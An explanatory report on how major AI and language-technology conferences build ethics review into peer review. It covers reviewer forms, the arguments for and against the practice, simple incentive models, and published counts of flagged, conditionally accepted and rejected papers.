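# Can peer review enforce ethical scrutiny of AI research?

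## How AI papers are reviewed and where ethics enters

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference publishes them. Reviewers have traditionally looked for errors, weak evidence and lack of novelty. Since 2020, the main artificial intelligence conferences have also asked them to say whether a paper raises ethical concerns, either in how the authors did the work or in what others might do with it. Some conferences send the papers that reviewers flag to a second group, recruited only to judge the ethics. Whether reviewers can do this well, and whether refusing a paper changes the research behind it, depends a good deal on how reviewing works.

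The most important publications in AI are usually full-length papers at one of a few annual conferences, rather than journal articles as in most sciences. The main conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Results in AI date quickly, and a conference decides by a fixed date, whereas a journal may take a manuscript through several rounds of revision. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewing policies in the two fields by surveying 63 conferences for AI and 48 journals for medicine.

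AI conferences differ from journals more in their review schedules than in their number of reviewers. Fichtl and colleagues counted 3.8 reviews per paper in a sample from ICLR and 3.1 in a sample from the journal *Nature Communications*. ICML's 2026 timetable ran from a submission deadline of January 28 to decisions on April 30, with four weeks for writing reviews. If a reviewer suspects an ethical problem, someone has to settle the matter before decisions are due.

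### One paper's route to a decision

Suppose a team trains a model that infers call-centre workers' moods from recordings of their calls, and submits a paper about it to NeurIPS under the 2026 rules. These rules are in a handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026).

The authors upload at most nine pages of main text, with their names removed, and a checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact. They do not have to write a separate section on the work's effects on society, and answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not grounds for rejection. NeurIPS allows them to post the paper publicly as a preprint before it is reviewed.

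The conference then sends the paper to several technical reviewers, the ordinary peer reviewers, whom it matches to papers by subject and by their own bids. An area chair, a more senior reviewer, oversees the reviews for a set of papers. NeurIPS (2026) gave reviewers in its datasets track from May 29 to June 25, and the main track shares that timetable.

Ethics comes up at three points on the review form. Reviewers say whether the authors have adequately addressed the limitations and implications of their work. They give an overall score from 1 to 6, and the top two scores require "no unaddressed ethical considerations". They also fill in the ethics flag, a box that marks whether a paper's ethics need review.

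Reviewers can answer the ethics question on the NeurIPS review form in three ways. They can tick that there are no concerns or only very minor ones. A reviewer who is sure of a serious problem ticks "clear major concern", explains it in the review and raises it with the area chair, and no ethics specialist needs to see the paper. NeurIPS gives the example of a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, which its rules forbid. A reviewer who suspects a serious problem but wants expert help picks one or more of eight subjects, including privacy and consent, and human rights including surveillance. A reviewer might well pick both for the mood-reading model. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to lower the score when they ask for an ethics review, because the request already means that the concern would justify rejection if it proved true.

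Ethics reviewers join only on request, and the conference recruits them solely to judge the ethics of flagged papers. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each to review up to five papers, mainly between July 6 and July 20. They first "validate or disprove" the technical reviewer's claim, as NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) put it. They also say whether the paper raises other concerns and whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk. They may find nothing wrong. The area chair can also flag papers and is told to make sure that questionable ones are flagged.

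Between July 13 and July 22, the area chair writes a first summary judgement, which may come before the ethics reviews. The authors then see all the comments, including those on ethics, and respond in writing. NeurIPS does not let them submit a revised paper at this stage, whereas ICLR allows revisions during the discussion. If the flag concerns the workers' consent, the NeurIPS authors can do little more than explain what they did or promise a change to the final version.

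The area chair recommends whether to accept a paper, and the program chairs, who organise the conference, make the final decision. Ethics reviewers have no vote. In extreme cases the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, regardless of its scientific quality. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) gave this power to the area chairs instead. Ordinary reviews become public after a paper is accepted, but ethics reviews become public only if the authors choose, so outsiders can seldom find out what happened after a paper was flagged for ethical concerns.

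### Three kinds of problem under one word

Conferences have used the word "ethics" for problems that have little in common, and some are much easier than others to check by reading the finished paper.

A research conduct issue is an ethical problem in how the authors did the work, such as missing consent or underpaid annotators (the people who label data for a model to learn from). ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, written for the shared reviewing system of the main conferences on language technology, describes an imagined paper whose authors give false information to a website's moderators to get an account, copy users' private posts and release them with the usernames still attached. A reader can find the usernames in the released data, but has to take the authors' word on whether anyone consented or what the annotators earned. If the authors leave out how they got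 the account, a reviewer has almost no way to discover it.

Downstream harm comes from later use of the results. ACL Rolling Review's example is a system that would reveal which people are LGBTQIA, including some who have not told anyone, and would wrongly label others. The reviewer in the example sees no way for the authors to avoid the harm, and suggests that they can at best promise not to release the model, data and code. The paper describes what the system does, so a reader has the main evidence, but the harm itself is a forecast about other people's behaviour. A reader can check whether the authors discuss it and can argue about how likely it is, but cannot verify it. This difficulty is greatest for dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. ICML's *Research Ethics* accordingly does not require authors to deal comprehensively with speculative uses of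 general-purpose methods. This is a wide exemption, because a great many AI papers propose such methods.

Integrity offences include plagiarism, invented results, and collusion between authors and reviewers. In ACL Rolling Review's example, the authors copy a figure from an earlier paper without credit and delete from it a rival method that beats their own. Anyone who opens the earlier paper can see this. Software also catches many offences. ICLR used largely automated scripts to investigate plagiarism, duplicate submissions and collusion at its 2024 conference. Fabricated data are much harder to spot from the text.

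Integrity offences mostly harm other researchers, and conferences now tend to handle them separately from other ethics concerns. ICML sends these cases directly to the program chairs instead of the ethics reviewers. ICLR has reviewers report plagiarism to the area chair or program chairs and uses its ethics report for other matters. This separation is recent and incomplete. ACL Rolling Review still lists dishonesty among the things an ethics reviewer may find, and NeurIPS included plagiarism in its ethics categories in 2021, so figures for "ethics flags" from those years include cases that don't involve harm to the public.

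### What an institutional review board covers

In fields such as medicine and psychology, a committee approves research on human subjects before it starts. In the United States this committee is called the institutional review board, or IRB, and other countries have similar boards. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) explain in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that researchers submit a description of the project, an assessment of its risks and proposed measures to address them, and that the board considers the foreseeable effects on the people being studied. The board pays much less attention to what others may later do with the results. Under US federal rules, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge when they assess risk.

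Most AI projects never go before such a board because nobody takes part in them as a subject. A typical team trains a model on existing data and tests it on a standard benchmark. The data may describe millions of real people, but the US rules generally cover only research that involves interaction with people or uses identifiable private information about them. A board would examine the mood-reading team's plan if the team recruited workers and recorded them, but it might decide it had nothing to review if an employer supplied an archive of anonymised recordings. Prunkl and colleagues noted that IRBs had historically been rare in computer science, but saw this changing as more AI work involved participants or their data. NeurIPS tells authors who work with participants to follow their own institution's process, and where no formal process exists, it accepts an informal equivalent, such as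 review by peers.

IRBs and conferences differ in timing as much as in scope. An IRB reviews a research plan and can stop or change it, while a conference reviews finished work. Conference reviewers can ask for another paragraph or the removal of a dataset, but by then the team has already collected the data and trained the model.

### From a 2018 proposal to the 2026 forms

The idea of using paper review to fill this gap dates from March 29, 2018, when Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues published *It's Time to Do Something* on the blog of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the computing society ACM. They proposed "a small change to the peer review process" that would make researchers consider the negative effects of their work as well as the positive ones.

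In 2020, NeurIPS required every submission to include an impact statement describing the work's possible good and bad effects on society. Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers answered separate questions about whether the statement was adequate and whether the submission raised ethical concerns. If the area chair shared a concern, reviewers with expertise in both ethics and machine learning looked at the paper. A submission could not be rejected solely for a weak impact statement, but the call for papers, quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, allowed rejection on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". ICLR also had a code of ethics by August 2020.

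In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist and published its first guidelines on what would count as an ethical problem. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) groups these problems under societal impact and research practice. A provisional code followed in 2022, and in April 2023 the conference adopted the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji) describes as an initial version. Few of the code's provisions on societal impact forbid anything. NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, but on most other subjects it expects authors to consider a risk or to communicate it. In 2023 ICLR tried a firmer approach, conditional acceptance, which required authors to address the ethics committee's concerns before their paper could be accepted.

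By 2026 reviewers at all three conferences had a way to raise the alarm, though the forms differed.

| Conference | What the reviewer fills in | Who acts on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS | A box for no or very minor concerns, a box for a clear major concern, or any of eight subjects for expert help | The area chair on clear concerns; ethics reviewers comment on the rest; the program chairs can reject in extreme cases |
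| ICML | A flag, the expertise an ethics reviewer should have (seven options) and a written explanation | Ethics reviewers, except that integrity cases go to the program chairs |
| ICLR | Two questions: is there a potential violation of the code of ethics, and if so, why | The area chair, with the program chairs and an ethics board |

### What it would take to enforce anything

"Enforce" is a stronger word than the conferences use. NeurIPS describes its ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process", and its main purpose is to advise authors. Peer review can enforce a standard in the ordinary sense only if the paper reaches a reviewer, the reviewer notices the problem, someone judges it correctly, and the judgment has consequences.

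Researchers do not have to submit their work to a conference, and a company can deploy a system without writing a paper. When a paper is submitted, the technical reviewers and the area chair are almost entirely responsible for noticing ethical problems, though the conference chose them for their knowledge of the science. Ethics reviewers can raise additional concerns, but ordinarily only about papers that someone else has already flagged.

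Reviewers need to avoid false alarms as well as misses. ACL Rolling Review warns ethics reviewers against faulting authors for paying annotators less than the British minimum wage, which does not apply worldwide, or for lacking IRB approval when they work in a country that has no IRBs. Its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* attribute a substantial number of mistaken flags to reviewers who noticed a missing section or an incomplete checklist, neither of which justifies a full ethics review.

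A conference can only demand changes, reject the paper or, at NeurIPS, revoke its publication later. Researchers can send a rejected paper to the next conference, and if they posted a preprint, readers already have the results.

All four conditions have to hold for the same paper, so moderate weakness at each step adds up quickly. If each condition held 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 41 per cent of papers with a real problem would face any consequence (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The 80 per cent figure is only illustrative and may be too high for some steps.

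## The case for and against giving reviewers this duty

Hecht and colleagues started the debate in 2018 by proposing that reviewers require authors to discuss the harm their work might do. They did not want conferences to reject papers for being harmful.

### What the 2018 proposal asked for

Hecht and colleagues complained that computing papers, grant applications and press releases describe the expected benefits to society but not the harms. They compared this to medical researchers reporting a treatment's benefits but ignoring its side effects. In a July 2018 speech quoted in Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018), Hecht said that computing researchers, much like people in the oil and tobacco industries, could tell their grandchildren that "we were just doing our jobs".

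Hecht and colleagues' remedy was for reviewers to require authors to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and to support each claimed effect, for instance by citing earlier research or reputable news reports. As a first test of which impacts are "reasonable", they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. This test is easy to apply, but it misses harms that journalists have not yet noticed.

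One of their examples is a paper that predicts illness from people's behaviour or social media posts. If the paper praised early diagnosis but ignored the tracking's possible effects on privacy and insurance, reviewers would reject it for misrepresenting its effects. If it discussed those effects rigorously, it could pass, even without a convincing argument that the benefits outweigh the harm.

Hecht and colleagues also considered work that would do more harm than good even with future safeguards. They wanted reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals for such work, because taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them. They thought conferences should still publish the papers. Universities and colleagues would instead hold a record of harmful projects against a researcher when deciding on jobs and tenure, as they already do with plagiarism. Hecht later advised NeurIPS authors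 that "it's not your job as a reviewer to judge submissions for their impacts", as quoted in *More than 10k scientific papers were retracted in 2023* on Andrew Gelman's blog.

NeurIPS went further in 2020 by allowing rejection on ethical grounds, so reviewers had to both check what authors disclosed and judge the harm itself. The non-profit Partnership on AI, in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), recommended giving these duties to different people. Technical reviewers would assess how well authors had engaged with possible harms, much as they assess authors' knowledge of earlier literature. A separate group from several disciplines would decide whether a risk justified withholding a paper, but would first look for ways to publish it safely, such as omitting details or giving the code only to vetted people. The Partnership warned against judging a paper's risk only by the dangers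 its authors admit, because authors would then hide the serious ones.

A conference can enforce disclosure quite easily. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the computer security conference USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory for 2025, it rejected over 20 per cent of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Several of the 20 security researchers interviewed for the paper warned that too much regulation would produce mere compliance, with authors getting language models to write the section. Hecht and colleagues had expected boilerplate but thought it better than no statement at all. Prunkl and colleagues were less sure, because a shallow statement can persuade authors and readers that someone has dealt with the risks.

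### Why publication gives reviewers leverage

The case for using peer review rests on researchers' need to publish, which lets whoever accepts their papers ask for something in return. The Partnership on AI calls publication "a key intervention point" because it brings benefits such as jobs, tenure, grants and prestige. Conferences can also act without waiting for a new law or agency. Prunkl and colleagues add that AI researchers know the technical limits of their work better than anyone, so their warnings could reach policymakers before a product does.

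This leverage is limited. Suppose, using invented numbers, that acceptance at a leading conference is worth 100 to an author, and that rejection followed by another attempt elsewhere is worth 80. The author will make changes that take up to 20 units of work, measured on the same scale. A paragraph on privacy takes perhaps 1, so the author will add it. Collecting the data again with proper consent might take 60, so the author would rather go elsewhere. A company researcher whose career doesn't depend on papers may not even write the paragraph.

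In *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (2022), Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues supported ethics review but thought the field knew too little about its effects. They asked conferences to study how authors and reviewers respond, try different procedures, and compare results in regular meetings that include outsiders. They noted that NeurIPS, which mostly publishes methods and theory, had an ethics process, while the top computer vision conferences, whose work is closer to applications, had none. They also suggested that conferences might begin with voluntary schemes, which give authors no reason to game the process. But a voluntary scheme gives up the conference's leverage over authors and may mostly attract those who already take the matter seriously.

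### Too late for the project, too early for the technology

Unlike IRBs and research funders, conference reviewers see a project only when it is finished. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, write that reviewers gain leverage "very late". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) feared that impact statements written at this stage would become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research.

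The best reply to the objection that review comes too late is that researchers write many papers, and those who expect next year's reviewers to ask about consent have a reason to obtain it now. The Partnership on AI wanted research group leaders to raise such questions while ideas are still forming, so that conferences would rarely have to withhold a paper. Review has this effect only if researchers expect reviewers to notice ethical problems and insist that they be addressed. Some decisions also remain open at the review stage, such as whether to release a dataset or a trained model.

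A second objection draws on the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge. He argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet tell what it will do. Once its effects are plain, too many people and businesses depend on it to change it easily. Conference reviewers usually meet a technique when it is new, and Prunkl and colleagues point out that even specialists struggle to foresee how society will use a general-purpose method. Reviewing projects earlier would help with the first objection but make this one worse, because reviewers would know even less about the results.

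Hecht and colleagues answered that authors already make forecasts when they promise benefits, so if nobody can foresee a method's effects, authors should delete those promises. They also thought many harms were predictable, such as the threat of driverless cars to jobs, which they said was obvious years ahead.

The case for giving reviewers this duty is stronger for some papers than for others. The Partnership on AI contrasts a new version of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, with a system that predicts people's social or economic behaviour. The first has so many possible uses that listing them would tell the reader very little, while the second has a few fairly obvious ones. The Partnership also suggests that authors discuss only what their own advance makes newly possible, and cite others on the general risks. Reviewers can reasonably demand a discussion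 of foreseeable uses, but a guess about the distant uses of a general method is a poor reason to reject a paper.

### Whether technical reviewers can judge the question

Few computer scientists have training in the social effects of technology. Prunkl and colleagues worried that asking them to assess these effects could trivialise the subject. They noted that asking ethicists whether a method of computing fairness is feasible might seem equally inappropriate. In *Cyborg perspectives on computing research reform*, a direct reply to the 2018 proposal, Williams and Gilbert (2019) also questioned whether most researchers were in a position to do what the proposal asked.

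A trial at a British research funder supports the worry. Prunkl and colleagues describe Owen and Goldberg's study of nanoscience researchers who had to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects in grant applications. Very few discussed environmental effects and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who looked at larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines. The study covered applicants rather than reviewers, but reviewers have less time and know the project less well.

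Security researchers interviewed for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) said they rely on the authors' explanations to assess the ethics when they review papers outside their expertise. Those explanations will not cover problems the authors overlooked.

Ethics reviewers are the obvious remedy, and Owen and Goldberg's applicants show why specialists help, but technical reviewers would still be useful. They might know that a supposedly anonymous dataset is easy to trace back to individuals, which an ethicist could miss. They would only need to notice moral questions, which takes less training than settling them, though a reviewer who has never thought about annotators' pay is unlikely to ask about it.

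### Papers that move to another conference

A reviewer's influence ends when the conference rejects the paper. Nishi and colleagues point out that reviewers at the next conference may never learn of the original concern and may not notice it themselves. In most of the resubmitted papers they traced, the authors had not changed the methods or procedures in question.

They propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern afresh, while the technical reviewers would not learn where the paper had been submitted before. In the invented example above, this would lower the value of trying elsewhere from 80 to perhaps 60, because the author would face the same question again. Reviewers could then obtain changes that burden the author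 by up to 40.

A scheme like this needs conferences to cooperate. Hantke and colleagues found that even the four leading security conferences have different ethics requirements, and that policies change from year to year. The scheme also wouldn't apply to preprints. For those, Hecht and colleagues suggested that technology journalists could ask researchers about the downsides before reporting a result. But journalists cover only a small fraction of papers, mostly the striking ones.

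### Politics and academic freedom

Reviewers asked to judge harm may in practice judge whether they like a paper's conclusions. NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, allowed that there might be legitimate reasons, such as biased data, but warned of "a fine line" between rejecting papers for those reasons and rejecting them because of the questions they ask. Outsiders did not know the criteria, so they could not tell which had happened.

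Clark, Jussim and colleagues make this objection about science in general in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023). They define scientific censorship as obstructing ideas for reasons other than low scientific quality, so refusing a sound paper because of its possible effects counts as censorship. They argue that the censors usually mean well and want to protect vulnerable groups. They also cite evidence that reviewers rate research more highly when it supports their own political views, and that people overestimate the harm research will do.

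Clark and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ceci and others in which ethics boards more often rejected proposals to study discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but did not apply them to both versions. A conference reviewer could do the same, knowingly or not, by calling an unwelcome paper's impact statement inadequate. Limiting reviewers to judging disclosure, as Hecht and colleagues wanted, therefore reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

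The objection applies mainly to downstream harm, which Clark and colleagues distinguish from measurable harm to research participants. They accept that restricting publication may be reasonable when the danger is extreme and demonstrable, as with research that raises the risk of a pandemic. Much of their evidence comes from psychology and the social sciences, where disputes about race and sex are common. That evidence probably applies to research on AI systems that infer personal traits from faces, and much less to research on faster training methods.

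Openness is the best available safeguard. Clark and colleagues want journals and conferences to publish reviews, including reviews of rejected papers if their authors agree. They also propose testing reviewers with papers that use identical methods but report opposite results, and comparing the harms experts predict with what later happens. The Partnership on AI suggests using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a standard, which would at least give authors a published text to argue from.

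Critics also have trouble combining this objection with the previous one. If a rejected paper soon appears at another conference or as a preprint, reviewers have neither suppressed the idea nor prevented much harm. The authors may still miss out on a job because they lack the publication.

### When the whole field does the same thing

Peer reviewers come from the same field as the authors and share many of its habits. If most laboratories collect text from websites without asking its writers, a reviewer who does the same is unlikely to object. Authors can also appeal to custom. Nishi and colleagues read several replies in which authors treated an ethical concern as a dispute about their discipline's conventions.

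Reviewers may notice an ethical problem but have no agreed standard for judging it, as happened at SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks. A paper submitted in 2015 described Encore, a system that measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people around the world without their knowledge or consent. Critics worried about users living under repressive governments. Prunkl and colleagues recount that, after long debates, the committee published the paper with a statement at the top noting the ethical controversy.

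The usual answer is to involve outsiders. Srikumar and colleagues regard including people who face existing or potential harm as a prerequisite for responsible research. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggested that reviewers imagine a technology from the position of people unlike themselves, which is easier but still relies on the same reviewers. Ethics reviewers ordinarily see only flagged papers, so they are least likely to see practices that everyone in the field considers normal. A conference could address this by also sending them a random sample of unflagged papers.

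Even then, it would be unfair to reject one team for doing what hundreds of accepted papers did. In such cases, it would be better to announce a new rule in advance and apply it to everyone. Srikumar and colleagues point to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists met to agree on how to handle the risks of recombinant DNA. Peer review is a poor way to make such rules, but it can help enforce them after a field has adopted them.

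### What a reviewer gains by looking

All this assumes that reviewers look for ethical problems. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) includes ICML's 2026 review form, which marks both the ethics flag and its accompanying explanation as optional. The Partnership on AI notes that researchers generally have more incentive to write papers than to review them.

A simple model shows why reviewers might not examine a paper's ethics even when doing so would be worthwhile. Suppose the examination takes effort *c* and averts a harm *H* with probability *q*. The expected benefit to everyone is *qH*, so the examination is worth doing if *qH* > *c*. The reviewer makes all of the effort but values only a share *s* of the benefit, because the harm would mostly fall on strangers. The reviewer therefore examines the paper only if *sqH* > *c*.

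As an invented example, suppose a proper examination takes 3 hours of work and has a 2 per cent chance of averting a harm equivalent to 1,000 hours. The expected benefit is 20 hours, far more than the time spent. A reviewer who values only 5 per cent of that benefit counts it as 1 hour and skips the examination. Only reviewers who value at least 15 per cent would do the work unprompted. Having several reviewers can make things worse, because each may expect another to catch the problem, which lowers the *q* that each adds.

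| Arrangement (all numbers invented) | Reviewer's benefit, in hours | Reviewer's cost, in hours | Does the reviewer look? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reward or penalty | 1 | 3 | No |
| Credit worth 2.5 hours for a proper examination | 3.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Penalty worth 100 hours for a missed problem, with a 10 per cent chance of discovery | 1.2 | 3 | No |
| Quick look and a flag, with an ethics reviewer to follow up | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |

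In the model, credit works only if the conference can tell whether a reviewer did a proper examination or just ticked the box. If it can't, the reviewer ticks the box, takes the credit and saves the 3 hours. Penalties work badly because serious problems are rare and seldom come to light, so the penalty in the table would have to exceed 1,000 hours, roughly half a year of full-time work, to change the reviewer's decision. A penalty that large would also tempt reviewers to flag everything.

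A dedicated ethics reviewer changes the result by making the technical reviewer's job smaller. Suppose that a technical reviewer spends 15 minutes on each paper and flags one in 20. The quick look misses some problems, so the chance of averting the harm falls from 2 to 1.5 per cent. That chance is still worth 0.75 hours to the technical reviewer, three times the time spent. The ethics reviewer then spends 5 hours on each flagged paper. Because the problems are concentrated in the flagged papers, each examination has a 30 per cent chance of averting the harm. An ethics reviewer who values only 5 per cent of the benefit would still consider that chance worth 15 hours, and so would do the work.

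With these numbers, the arrangement fails unless a technical reviewer's 15-minute look catches at least a quarter of the problems that a full examination would find, because below that share the look isn't worth the reviewer's time.

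## What conference ethics reviews have flagged, changed and rejected

Technical reviewers flag some papers for ethical concerns, but conferences seldom reject a paper because of them. NeurIPS reviewers flagged roughly 3 to 5.5 per cent of submissions each year from 2021 to 2024. In 2021 the conference rejected one of the 265 flagged papers in its main track on ethical grounds, and in 2023 ICLR rejected none of its 190. Ethics reviewers far more often asked authors to discuss a risk or explain what they had done.

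### The published counts

The organisers of NeurIPS and ICLR have described their ethics reviews in blog posts and fact sheets. In language technology, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs an annual conference of the same name, along with NAACL (its North American meeting), EACL (the European one) and EMNLP (on empirical methods). Its *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* compiles figures from the ethics chairs of each conference.

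| Conference | Submissions | Flagged | Reviewed for ethics | Conditional acceptances | Ethical rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2020 | – | – | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 250 | 8 | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | – | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | – | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | – | – | – |
| ICLR 2023 | – | 190 | at least 20 | 5 | 0 |
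| EMNLP 2020 | – | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 1,967 | 156 | 113 | 15 recommended | 4 recommended |
| ACL 2021 | – | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | – | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | – | 83 | 83 | 55 | 0 or 2 |
| ACL 2024 | – | 391 | 56 | 51 with minor or major issues | 4 recommended |
| EMNLP 2024 | – | 369 | 73 | 47 | – |
| ACL 2025 | – | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | – | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

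A dash means the organisers' accounts give no figure. Some other entries are uncertain. For EMNLP 2023, ACL lists two rejections but also says that no paper was rejected for ethics reasons. The EACL 2026 chair was unsure about conditional acceptances, and thought some area chairs might have acted on the ethics reviews without telling anyone. The table omits EMNLP 2021, for which ACL records 145 conditional acceptances but only 76 reviewed papers.

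NeurIPS's two counts for 2022 also disagree. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reported 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave 362 and 112 for the same conference, in a table marked "preliminary". Neither post explains the difference. The removal of mistaken flags could explain the fall in the main track, but not the rise in the datasets track. Using the later counts lowers the main track's flag rate from 4.0 to 3.5 per cent and raises the datasets track's from 18 to 25 per cent.

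NeurIPS (2024) put the flagged share at 5.48 per cent, up from 3.77 per cent the year before, but did not report what happened to the flagged papers. The fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) lists 21,575 submissions but no flag count. The ACL conferences are the best source for outcomes after 2023.

### Which papers get an ethics review

How harsh a conference's record looks depends partly on which papers reach an ethics reviewer. In 2020 NeurIPS told technical reviewers to score papers independently of any ethics flag. A flagged paper reached an ethics reviewer only if it had strong technical reviews and the area chair agreed. Thirteen papers qualified, according to the organisers' account quoted by Computational Complexity, and 11 of them were rejected or conditionally accepted.

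In 2021, NeurIPS assigned ethics reviewers to every paper that at least one reviewer had flagged, even if it was unlikely to be accepted, because the organisers thought all authors could benefit from the advice. Ethics review led to conditional acceptance or rejection for only nine of the 250 papers reviewed.

This comparison exaggerates the change, since most of the 250 papers were rejected for other reasons and never needed an ethical decision. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted 16 per cent of its flagged papers, or about 42, and rejected one on ethical grounds. That makes about 43 flagged papers that were otherwise good enough to accept, and nine is about a fifth of them. The 2020 figure of 11 out of 13 is still much higher, probably because the area chair had already screened out the doubtful flags.

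NAACL's 2021 ethics review also covered weak papers. According to NAACL's report on the process, the ethics chairs first removed 43 of the 156 flagged papers, mostly because the reviewer had ticked the box without writing a reason. Each remaining paper went to two ethics reviewers from outside the authors' country. ACL now recommends using reviewers from other countries at all its conferences, because ethics reviewers may come under pressure from their own institutions or governments. Of the 30 papers still in contention, the chairs cleared 11, recommended conditions for 15 and recommended rejecting four.

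In 2023, ICLR was more selective about which papers it referred to ethics experts. Its five program chairs went through all 190 flagged papers themselves and referred only those that needed expert review. They did not refer a paper about a possibly biased model if nobody had deployed the model and they saw no immediate harm, or a study of human subjects if it carried no obvious risk. If authors seemed to have no right to their data, the paper went to the senior organisers and ICLR's legal team. The ethics committee examined at least 20 papers in detail. Under these rules, the committee would rarely have considered downstream harm, because a research paper usually describes something nobody has deployed yet.

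ICLR also gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, though it promised an ethics review for any lower-scoring paper it might accept. This saves a lot of work, but researchers who submit a weak paper may hear nothing about its ethics before they send it to another conference. NAACL gave weak papers an ethics review partly so that rejected authors would get guidance too.

The ACL conferences now mostly use ACL Rolling Review, where ethics chairs check each flag and decide whether the paper needs a full ethics review. Under ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, one ethics reviewer per paper is enough, but ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* for the 2025 conference set a target of two where possible. It also set a target of screening flags within 48 hours. At ACL 2024, only 75 of the 391 flagged papers needed a full ethics review after the first check, according to ACL's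 *2024Q3 Reports* (2024).

### Who makes the decision

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS initially had something close to a veto. Michael Littman, then the conference's communications chair, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020) that a flagged paper's acceptance would be "contingent on the positive assessment" of the ethics reviewers. The technical reviewers, area chairs, senior area chairs and program chairs all took part in assessing the four papers that were rejected.

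In 2021 the program chairs and ethics chairs decided serious cases together. For the datasets track in 2022, the ethics chairs could only make recommendations, and the track chairs made the final decisions. Chen and Lakkaraju (2024), the ethics co-chairs that year, described the main review as the "sole decision making process" for accepting papers and said ethics reviewers gave feedback and suggested ways to reduce harm.

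ACL has taken care not to make its ethics reviewers solely responsible for ethics. At its 2021 conference, an area chair rejected a paper for ethical reasons during ordinary reviewing. When the program chairs asked the ethics chairs to weigh in, the ethics chairs deferred to the area chair because they did not want to set a precedent that only the ethics review could reject a paper on these grounds. ACL still tells ordinary reviewers that having an ethics committee should not discourage them from rejecting a paper over its ethics. Counts of ethical rejections may therefore be too low, because nobody tallies the ones made in ordinary reviewing.

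### What the flags are about

Ethics flags cover a range of subjects, and none dominates. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 52 papers for potential applications and impact, 51 for privacy and security, and 47 for research integrity, which included plagiarism. There were also 34 flags for discrimination or bias, 30 for responsible research practice, 28 for legal compliance and 22 for inadequate evaluation of data or algorithms. Only the flags for potential applications and impact, about a fifth of the total, were directly about downstream harm, although some of the bias flags probably concerned it too.

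By 2023 bias had become the most common subject of ethics flags, with 122 main-track papers, up from 47 in 2022. NeurIPS described this as nearly triple the rate, but it had divided the 2023 count by the 2022 total of 362 flagged papers. Dividing by the 2023 total of 395 gives 31 per cent, up from 13 per cent, or about 2.4 times the rate. Some of the rise comes from a change to the form, which required reviewers to name a subject in 2023. In 2022 they had named no subject for 80 papers and ticked "I don't know" for 38.

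Reviewers flag papers that introduce datasets far more often than others. In the later NeurIPS figures, they flagged 25 per cent of papers in the datasets track in 2022 and 11 per cent in 2023, compared with 3.5 and 3.2 per cent in the main track. A dataset paper has to describe where its data came from, so reviewers can see whether people agreed to take part or the authors took the material from websites. NeurIPS read the fall between the two years as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That could be right, but the track also more than doubled in size and may have drawn a different mix of papers, and reviewers may have become less inclined to flag papers.

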